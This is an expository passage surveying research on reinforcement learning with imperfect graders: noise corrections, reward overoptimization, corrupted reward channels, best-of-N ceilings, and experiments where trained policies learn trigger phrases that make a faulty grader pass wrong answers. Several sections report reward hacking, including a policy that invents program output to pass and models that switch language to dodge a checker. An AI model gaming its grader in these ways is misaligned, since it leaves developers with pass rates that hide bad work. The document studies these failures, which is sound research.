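The collapse in the last row is faster than the equation predicts. At J = −0.1, the model should have declined less than a third as fast as it improved in the 14.6% run, which gained 1.8 points, but it lost nearly all its performance. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model deteriorates, it may write longer responses that hit the length limit and automatically score zero. Those extra false fails would lower J further. The runs were also too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, as "rate, not fate" predicts.

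### Flipping whole groups

Other experiments flip all the verdicts on a question together. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. For a random share of questions, they rewarded every wrong answer and no right ones.

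With 40% of questions flipped, J was only 0.2, but the model rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards. Training failed with 50% flipped, where J is zero. However, Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, collapsed in the same study with 30% flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its progress.

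In a second experiment, which makes the Qwen model's tolerance of noise less impressive, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to". The model peaked at 70.2%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to answer. They conclude that the model had learned to reason before this training and needed only a push to use the right patterns. If so, most of the climb from 5% to 72% required very little information from the grader, and training on a task that demanded new knowledge might tolerate much less noise. On open-ended questions scored by reward models, whose errors are not random, the same model did about equally well with graders that were 75% and 85% accurate but clearly worse with one that was 65% accurate.

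Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. In their main experiment, they used a single random draw for each group of 16 outputs to determine whether to invert every test result in the group. They scored each run's best checkpoint by the share of tests it passed on 90 held-out problems. Training without inverted results raised this score from 49% to 90%.

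| Share of groups flipped | J | Change from clean training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.3 |
| 50% | 0 | −30.1 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 10% setting runs from −2.6 to +1.4, which is consistent with either a small loss or a small gain. Even in the 50% setting, the model finished well above its starting point, partly because the flips did not affect a fixed penalty for responses without any code, so part of the reward signal stayed reliable.

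An earlier version of the paper reports a score of 60.3% on graduate-level science questions with 30% of groups flipped and 60.0% with none flipped. But clean training had raised the score by only six points, so any effect of the noise would be hard to detect.

Flipping outputs one at a time did more damage. Qwen3 8B reached 86.4% when Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of 10% of individual outputs, and 85.4% when they inverted 10% of individual test results. Lv and colleagues had predicted that individual flips would slow training but hardly change its result. The division by s suggests why they were wrong for GRPO. A group-wide flip reverses an update but leaves the group's internal comparison intact, so nine correct updates outweigh one reversed update. Individual flips mix false verdicts with true ones in the same group. This does little harm when the policy is right half the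 time, but when it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the false verdicts outnumber the rare true ones that carry the information.

### A sweep that could not detect direction

Plesner and colleagues also varied f and m separately, in 25 combinations from 5% to 50%. The design used two random draws per group. One, with probability m, turned every pass into a fail. The other, with probability f, turned every fail into a pass. There are three possible results:

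- Neither draw takes effect, with probability (1 − f)(1 − m), and the scores are correct.
- Both take effect, with probability fm, and every score changes sign.
- Exactly one takes effect. All the outputs then receive the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Swapping f and m changes none of these probabilities. Plesner and colleagues prove that the whole distribution of scores also stays the same, apart from a negligible effect of the penalty for missing code. This design therefore cannot reveal any difference between false passes and false fails. The average signal is again J times the clean signal.

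With f = 0.05 and m = 0.5 the model reached 89.6%, and with the rates swapped it reached 87.8%. The 1.8-point difference reflects chance, since each setting ran from a single random seed. Without the proof, a reader could mistake it for evidence that false passes are worse.

An earlier version of the paper concluded that precision (the share of passed work that is good) matters more than recall (the share of good work that passes). It based this on results from two AI judges that replaced the unit tests. Both recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge also passed much more wrong code, and the model trained with it peaked at 70.4%, compared with 87.1% for the larger judge. This comparison does not isolate the effect of error direction, because the smaller judge was also less accurate overall and its errors were systematic, so the policy could have learned to trigger them.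 The current version does not rank precision above recall, and states that its asymmetric sweep does "not establish a general precision–recall preference".

### Larger losses from random flips

In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), Omar El Mansouri and colleagues flipped individual rewards and found much larger losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. The paper's theory still guarantees improvement under noise, but it predicts a weaker signal and a worse endpoint.

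The set-up accounts for at least some of this. The runs had a fixed length, so slower learning meant lower final accuracy. They included a KL penalty, under which a smaller J lowers the final accuracy even in Rad and colleagues' model. They also left out clipping, which usually limits how much one update can change the probability of an output. In a short test, restoring it raised accuracy under noise by about six points. Together with the choice of model, these choices changed the effect of random noise by far more than the 1.4 points that separated false passes from false fails in Rad and colleagues' runs, although none of them concerns the direction of the errors.

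*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that no level of noise is safe, but it studied wrong reference answers, which are persistent errors.

### When random rewards seem to work

Completely random rewards have J = 0, so they should not improve the policy. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

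Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation:

1. Clipping. Random rewards push in no direction on average, but Shao and colleagues argue that clipping skews the updates towards what the model already tends to do. This model tends to solve mathematics problems by writing out code, and doing so more often improves its answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite work that found this skew too small to matter and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family.
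2. Memorised test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and incorrect rewards produced none, or small and unstable gains.
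3. A good match between model and task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped Qwen and Llama models on some logic tasks that suited them. They did not help Llama on mathematics, or either model on harder logic problems. It concludes that contamination alone cannot explain the pattern.

The new arithmetic problems are strong evidence that memorisation produced much of the original effect on MATH-500. The logic results suggest that something else also contributes, since they extend to a second family of models. On any of these explanations, the gains come from what the model had already learned, because the random rewards carried no information about which answers were right.

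Lv and colleagues tested robustness using a Qwen model on MATH-500, where even uninformative rewards may help, so the small loss with 40% of rewards flipped probably understates how much noise hurts performance elsewhere. This is less of a concern for the coding experiments, since random rewards added only 0.6 points in Rad and colleagues' runs.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

The correction that Natarajan and colleagues devised for noisy labels has a counterpart for rewards. Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the backward correction. It replaces the observed reward with

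(observed reward − f)/J.

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, J is 0.7, so the reward for a pass becomes 1.29 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.14. A good output passes 80% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, so their average rewards are 1 and 0, which are the true rewards.

As with labels, the developer needs to know both f and m, and a small J makes the corrected rewards large and erratic. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which would undo the correction, so developers must apply it after those steps, as Gupta and Joshi note. When every prompt has the same error rates, the subtraction already removes f, and dividing by J only makes the updates larger. The correction can also restore the balance between noisy prompts and clean ones when the rates vary between prompts.

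The forward correction needs only m. It is designed to correct the direction of the average update, not its size. For example, it can give every pass a weight of +m and every fail a weight of −(1 − m). A good output then averages (1 − m)m − m(1 − m) = 0, and a bad output averages fm − (1 − f)(1 − m) = −J. Bad outputs become rarer, as they would with perfect rewards, and f affects only how fast this happens.

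A correction that needs only m is convenient for answer checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Cai and colleagues estimated m during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small AI verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false fails depended on the format of the answer. With real checkers, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated the error rates of real reward models from a labelled sample, and its correction added up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

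Cai and colleagues also found that uncorrected noise can hurt performance outside the trained task, which a developer who measured only the trained skill would miss. The accuracy of one small Llama model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

Both corrections assume that f is the same for every bad output and m for every good output. Like the correction for labels, they therefore barely help when a particular phrase triggers the false passes.

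## Why optimisation seeks out overrated outputs

When a particular phrase triggers false passes, optimisation can make them more common. In the simplest kind of optimisation, a chooser takes the highest-scored option. Suppose there are ten options, each truly worth 7 out of 10. If the grader scores one of them at 2, the chooser takes another and loses nothing. Underrating an option does harm only when no alternative is nearly as good. But if the grader gives a 9 to an eleventh option worth 2, the chooser takes it and loses five points.

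The grader doesn't have to lean towards high scores for this to happen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where a score is the true value plus independent noise that averages zero, both following bell curves. If an option scores s above the average, its true value exceeds the average by, on average,

s × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of noise).

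If true quality and grader error have equal variance, an option that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, only 1.5 points better than the mean. The errors average out to zero across all the options, but they tend to be positive among the highest-scoring ones.

Someone who picks the highest-scoring output just once is likely to pick an overrated one, even if the grader's errors are random. Random errors average out over training, so only persistent errors steer the policy towards overrated outputs. Plesner and colleagues redrew their noise each time a prompt came up, and they point out that such experiments do not model a grader's persistent blind spots.

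### A reliable trick against honest work

Suppose a policy's honest method is right 40% of the time, and the grader makes random errors on it with f = m = 0.1. Honest work passes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of the time. The policy also has a worthless trick that always passes because it hits a blind spot in the grader, so the trick's average reward is 0.58 higher. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of the trick against honest work by exp(η × reward gap), where η is the learning rate. If the trick starts with 1% of the probability, training proceeds as follows after t steps.

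| ηt | Share of outputs using the trick | Outputs that pass | Outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 9% | 47% | 36% |
| 8 | 51% | 72% | 20% |
| 12 | 91% | 95% | 3% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress.

False fails speed up this process. If m rises from 0.1 to 0.4, honest work passes only 30% of the time, and the trick's share at ηt = 8 grows from 51% to 73%. Random false passes slow it down. With f = 0.4 and m = 0.1, honest work passes 60% of the time and the trick's share is only 20%. A developer can therefore weaken an exploitable false pass by reducing false fails elsewhere. This still holds if the honest method improves, which the table leaves out. Perfect work passes at a rate of 1 − m, so the trick keeps an advantage of 0.1 at m = 0.1, even over a policy that never makes a mistake, and loses that advantage at m = 0.

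A trick that passes no more often than honest work has no advantage, and one that the policy never samples stays at zero. How much a trick's rarity slows its spread depends on the algorithm. Under the rule above, a trick that starts with probability one in a million reaches half of all outputs at ηt = 24, only three times as late as the 1% trick. Plain policy gradient, which underlies GRPO, also scales each change in the log-odds by the product of the two options' probabilities. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this scaling makes the one-in-a-million trick take about 9,000 times as long as the 1% trick to reach half of all outputs.

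### Errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs gain probability under plain policy gradient. In the simplest version of their model, an output gains or loses ground in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. Two kinds of error then do little harm:

- Wrong scores below the starting average. If the average reward is 0.42, an output loses probability whether the grader gives it 0 or 0.2. The exception is the best output, since a low score there can keep the policy from ever finding it.
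- Wrong scores on outputs that are improbable at the start. They barely change the course of training, even if the algorithm could take every possible output into account. But the starting probability that the guarantee allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so it says little about very long runs.

Some false fails even help, by removing the reward for mediocre answers. Suppose that a mediocre answer worth 0.5 has a starting probability of 20%, the best answer, worth 1, has 0.1%, and everything else is worthless. The average reward is about 0.1, so the push towards the mediocre answer is nearly 90 times as strong as the push towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that such an answer can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. A grader that scored it 0 would remove that delay. By the same reasoning, a grader that overrates bad work only up to a middling score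 can slow learning without causing collapse. Partial credit can have the same effect if the policy starts out much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

These proofs cover a simple type of policy, a single prompt and exact updates. To test the idea beyond these conditions, Shang and colleagues adapted the usual accuracy measure for reward models to weight errors by their expected harm. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the adapted measures typically predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

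### Corrupted rewards in general

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask what any agent could achieve when persistent errors affect its rewards. In their model, an agent's actions move it between situations, called states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function converts into the reward the agent observes. This function can differ from state to state. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. Another is an imagined house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor.

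An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the truth, and its worst-case regret is its regret in the worst environment it might face. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. The robot may suspect the reward it gets in the shower, but it has just as much reason to suspect the reward for baking a cake.

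An agent therefore needs to assume more about the errors than a limit on their number. Suppose there are 100 states with observed rewards from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. Only two states are corrupt. The state that appears to be worth 1 is really worth 0.01, and the state that appears to be worth 0.01 is really worth 1. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the overrated state and has a regret of 0.99 per step, almost the maximum. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that knows about the possible corruption and tries to maximise true reward can do just as badly. It cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt, so it settles in the state whose observed reward seems the best sign of high true reward, which may be a corrupt state.

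Of the two errors, overrating causes almost all of the damage. If only the underrated state were corrupt, the agent would settle in a state truly worth 1 and lose nothing. If only the overrated state were corrupt, the agent would get 0.01 while the best alternative was worth 0.99. In ordinary reinforcement learning, nothing contradicts the inflated reward, because an agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state.

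One remedy is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. Suppose that at most q of N states are corrupt and that good states are common, with at most a share δ of states worth less than δ, for every δ. Then at least (1 − δ)N states reach the threshold, and the agent's average true reward is at least

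δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), which limits the average regret to

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and its regret is at most 0.06. If a tenth of the states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.53. The agent must choose at random among states rather than actions, because if many actions lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks actions at random will usually end up there. A language model would have the same problem if a trick worked in a thousand wordings.

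The other remedy is to get feedback about a state from outside it. A robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards, and bring its average regret down to zero, if it can observe every state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are wrong, so a majority vote always gives the right answer.

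This works for errors that depend on where the agent is, such as those from a wet sensor. It does not help if all the observers share a misconception about the state they are judging. An AI judge that passes any response beginning "Thought process:" will pass it wherever the question comes from, and adding more judges may help little. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading AI judges were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

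### Resampling until an answer passes

A developer can also optimise against a grader without training anything, by sampling answers from a model until one passes. Let g be the share of the model's answers that are good. Each try yields a good answer that passes with probability (1 − m)g and a bad one that passes with probability f(1 − g). The accuracy of the answer that finally passes is therefore

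(1 − m)g / [(1 − m)g + f(1 − g)].

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula, so more tries cannot raise the ceiling. The results below are for a model that is right 20% of the time and three graders with J = 0.8.

| Grader | f | m | Average number of tries | Accuracy of the passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 69% |
| Lenient | 0.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 56% |
| Strict | 0 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 100% |

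False passes lower the share of passing answers that are good, while false fails mostly add extra tries. The odds that a passing answer is good are g/(1 − g) × (1 − m)/f, where g is the share of all answers that are good, m is the false-fail rate and f is the false-pass rate. Halving f doubles these odds, but removing every false fail from the symmetric grader improves them by only a ninth. A grader that failed 90% of good answers and passed no bad ones would still deliver only good answers, each after 50 tries on average.

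This holds even for random errors. Randomness helps only if the developer grades the same answer again. If the symmetric grader's errors are random and an answer must pass twice, f falls to 0.01 and m rises to 0.19, which raises the accuracy from 69% to 95%. If the errors are persistent, the second check gives the same result as the first and the accuracy stays at 69%.

The ceiling may not matter when the number of tries is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false passes lower the chance of ending up with a correct answer by at most the number of tries times f. If f is 0.1%, ten tries lose at most one percentage point. At 1,000 tries the bound reaches 100 percentage points, so it no longer limits the loss.

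Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling using two sets of short programming problems. The original tests served as the grader, and much larger hidden test suites determined whether a program was correct. This setup has no false fails, so all the grader's errors are false passes. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models could not have matched the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

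They also counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each false pass as a loss, then looked for the best limit on the number of tries. When each false pass counted as a loss of 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models shown, even though extra tries carried no penalty of their own. When the loss was large enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

An answer that passes on a later try is less likely to be correct. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The grader passes 5% of wrong answers (f = 0.05) and every correct one (m = 0), and each task is retried until an answer passes. About 6% of the answers that pass on the first try are wrong. By the tenth try, practically all the easy tasks already have a passing answer, and 83% of the answers that pass are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that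 the share of wrong answers rose steeply for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, and gradually for others, for reasons they could not identify.

A similar problem occurs in mathematics when an answer checker passes a correct final answer reached through flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy generally rose with more samples under both program and human grading, but the gap between the two scores persisted.

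Many graders give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for a pass. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a stricter threshold raises accuracy, up to a limit, but requires more samples. The paper uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of good answers passed, 1 − m, against the share of bad answers passed, f, as the threshold varies. If even the strictest thresholds pass some bad answers, the limit depends only on g and the slope of the curve at its origin, which is the ratio (1 − m)/f at those thresholds. For a model that is right 20% of the time, a slope of 9 limits accuracy to 69%, and a slope of 100 limits it to 96%. Picking the highest-scored of N samples leads to the same limit as N grows.

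Results at small sampling budgets do not show what accuracy a grader approaches at large ones, because they depend on the opposite end of the curve, where the grader passes nearly everything. On one grade-school mathematics question, several AI graders performed almost identically up to three samples per answer and then diverged. Dorner and colleagues prove that two graders can match arbitrarily closely up to any chosen budget, after which one approaches perfect accuracy and the other approaches zero. Accuracy can approach zero only if the highest scores are worse evidence of quality than somewhat lower ones, which happens when many of the top-scoring answers are overrated. Without such a reversal, accuracy under best-of-N sampling never falls as N grows.

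*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) considers the generator's coverage as well as the ceiling, because a grader can only select from what the model produces. Small errors can also compound when a grader steers generation step by step. If errors raise the odds of a flawed path by 5% at each step, the odds rise about elevenfold over 50 steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that seemingly benign errors in such a grader can cause standard methods to fail catastrophically.

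Dorner and colleagues also connect resampling to training. With a checker whose verdicts are fixed and a vanishing KL penalty, the ideal trained policy produces the same distribution as resampling. On a single question, perfect training therefore makes a trick no more common than resampling does. If honest answers pass 42% of the time and a trick with 1% of the initial probability always passes, the trick makes up 2.3% of passing answers. The earlier example had a much worse outcome because it assumed that the policy could not favour the honest attempts that would pass. That assumption is closer to training on many questions, where a correct answer has to be worked out each time but one stock phrase may pass on all of them.

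### Reward models and the penalty for drifting

Reward models give graded scores, so training can keep pushing the policy towards higher ones. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied the effects using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used this model to label the data for smaller reward models, then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The large model's scores rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

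They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. When they picked the best of n samples, the true score followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) fitted better. Larger reward models and more training data improved the true scores. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early, since the policy scored no better at any given distance from its starting point, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings.

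The independent noise described at the start of this section cannot produce such a fall, because under that formula the true value keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines which other kinds of error could cause one, and when a KL penalty would help.

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by at least 1 by giving a probability of 1/1,000 to outputs overrated by 1,000 or more, which requires a KL divergence of only about 0.013. With outputs overrated by a million and a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 0.00003. The average score can therefore rise by any amount for almost no penalty,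 while nearly all of the policy's outputs are no better than before. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t) instead, the same gain requires a divergence of about 1 in both cases, and the penalty works as intended. For light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, they prove that true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Whether errors are independent of quality matters as much as the tails. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The grader scores outputs exactly if their quality is above 1 or below −1, and adds noise with a mean of zero to those in between, so no level of quality is overrated on average. But an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a large error on a middling output than from extraordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues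 put the average quality of such top scorers at 0 in the limit, while a direct calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy band. With either figure, harder optimisation eventually stops producing better work. Persistent errors can therefore mislead optimisation even if overrating and underrating are balanced, because the search selects the overrated outputs.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both seemed to have light tails, although one set of results was ambiguous. A direct search for overrated text also found little to exploit, though it covered only a small part of the possible texts. A policy that used the search's best result 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a divergence of 13. Kwa and colleagues think the decline Gao's team saw probably came from errors that depend on true quality, though they do not rule out heavier tails in OpenAI's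 reward models.

The amount of human feedback limits how far optimisation is worth taking. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation adds risk without adding benefit. Data helps slowly: going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises the ceiling by less than 3%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It also held when the comparisons contained random errors, which in the theory change the size of the guaranteed gain but not how it grows with data.

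Pass-or-fail rewards cannot have heavy tails because they never exceed 1, but a KL penalty doesn't distinguish a trick from an improvement. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, which is the rule from the worked example with ηt = 1/β. A weight of 1/4 holds the trick to 9% of outputs, compared with 51% at 1/8. At 1/4, a flawless honest method that started at 1% and competed only against the old method would reach just 6%. Its share would be smaller than the trick's because false fails limit its pass rate to 90%.

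## Training experiments with learnable false passes

The worked examples above set in advance how often a trick appears and how often it passes. In a real training run, the policy has to find the trick among its own outputs, and the trick may come with other habits that help or harm its work. To study this, Egashira and colleagues added known faults to a perfect grader.

### One task and many faulty graders

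The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute every correct answer, so the experimenters could track both true accuracy and the share of answers the faulty grader passed at each step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect grader. The table shows accuracy on 500 further problems after training.

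| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails right answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
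| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers within 100% of the right value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, true accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it. In a plateau, true accuracy rises and then stalls well below the clean run. In a collapse, it falls, often to almost zero.

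Every systematic false pass in the table did more damage than any of the random errors, including those that affected half of all wrong or right answers. Among the random errors, neither false passes nor false fails were consistently worse. At a rate of 50%, Qwen lost 3.4 points with false passes and 1.5 with false fails, while OLMo lost 6.1 and 13.5. OLMo's run with 50% false fails had not made up those 13.5 points when training stopped, so calling it a delay understates the damage.

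The systematic false fails did little harm because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. They did so even with the checker that rejected every correct answer in English, where m started close to 1. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repetitive English words that the language detector did not recognise as English. In both cases m fell quickly, and normal learning followed after a longer delay.

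Training plateaued with the graders that accepted approximate answers because, within about 50 steps, almost every answer fell inside the tolerance and passed. This left GRPO almost no differences in reward to learn from.

Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" fault, which plateaued, solved 90.0% of problems at least once, about as many as the cleanly trained model (91.0%). The "python" model, which collapsed, solved 4.0%. The "Certainly" model could still solve most problems, but unreliably. It may also have learned less than its 64.3% score suggests, because lowering the sampling temperature alone raised the untrained model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%.

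The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, though its training lasted only 250 steps. All this evidence comes from one kind of arithmetic problem and from faults the experimenters designed.

### What the trigger brings with it

"Certainly" and "python" each guarantee a pass from their respective graders, but the two words tend to appear in different kinds of answer. A policy trained with the "Certainly" fault opened its answer with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. A policy trained with the "python" fault wrote a short program, which it could not run, and made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such policy reported −33.0534.

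Both answers pass, so training reinforces the whole pattern in which the trigger occurs. When the trigger is "python", training also penalizes the honest method. If one answer to a problem contains the word and passes, an honest attempt at the same problem that goes wrong and fails gets a negative score. About four in five honest attempts go wrong early in training, so the policy unlearns step-by-step arithmetic before it gets good at it.

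To measure this difference in advance, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. Each of the policy's answers gets the GRPO score it would have received from a perfect grader, and the conditional advantage is the average of these scores over the answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in Sₜ,

where Sₜ is the set of answers containing trigger t and A*(y) is the perfect grader's score for y. Suppose two of four answers to a problem are right. The scores are then +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +⅓, while a phrase that appears only in a wrong answer has −1. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

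They then trained a separate OLMo model for each of 51 three-word triggers. Each trigger appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four examples show how conditional advantage and initial frequency work together.

| Phrase that always passes | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
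| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or fairly rare. They appear in normal working, so they spread as the policy improves, and soon wrong answers containing them also pass. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, frequency determined whether training was unharmed or failed. "Let me verify" disappeared from the policy's answers, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt's instructions, and the policy ended up copying the prompt repeatedly instead of answering.

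It is less clear why a rare trigger disappears even when every answer containing it passes. Egashira and colleagues say only that correct work does not reinforce it. The likely explanation is that training makes a rare behaviour more common only slowly, and meanwhile the honest method improves and takes over. "Rare" here still means about one answer in twenty, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about tricks that a policy produces once in a million attempts. The two measures together predicted the broad pattern for phrases, but single words followed it less consistently.

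The same fault can also be harmless to one model and harmful to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python" during training, so the "python" fault had no effect on it. It did worse than the other models with the "Certainly" fault, perhaps because it already gave many correct answers without that word. When the grader accepted approximate answers, the model collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%, where it still reached a plateau. The off-by-one checker that Xin audited also has a 0.01% tolerance. A policy can gain little from this tolerance on whole-number answers, but a small slip in decimal arithmetic can easily fall within it.

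Some systematic false passes are hard to learn. When the grader passed any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the models mostly did not learn to write answers of that length. The false-pass rate usually stayed below 0.3, and the fault only delayed training. Ranges near 300 tokens, the natural length of a good answer, did more harm.

A grader's error rates before training are a poor guide to how much it will damage the policy. A trigger that the untrained model seldom produces barely raises the false-pass rate f, so a grader that will ruin the policy can start with a J close to 1. A grader that passes half of all wrong answers at random has a J of 0.5, but the two models trained with it lost only 3 and 6 points.

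### A trigger that works half the time

In the runs described so far, the trigger always worked, but Egashira and colleagues also tested an unreliable version of the "python" fault. When wrong answers containing the word passed 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse. The Qwen model at first declined as before, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When such answers passed only half the time, neither model exploited the fault, and training was almost as good as with a perfect grader.

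Gupta and Joshi attribute the last result to the half-time trigger having too low a conditional advantage. That cannot be the reason, because conditional advantage depends on true scores and does not change with how often the trigger works. A better explanation is that, as in the earlier worked example, a trick becomes more common only while it passes more often than honest work. Answers in the "python" style are nearly always wrong, so they pass about as often as the trigger works. Honest arithmetic passes about 20% of the time at first, but its pass rate can reach 85% or more. It soon overtakes a trick that passes half the time, takes longer to overtake one that passes 80% of the time, and never overtakes one that always passes.

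Randomness therefore protects a policy even when the fault has a trigger, provided that honest work can eventually pass more often than the trick. If honest work on a task never passed more than 30% of the time, the trigger that works half the time would keep its advantage.

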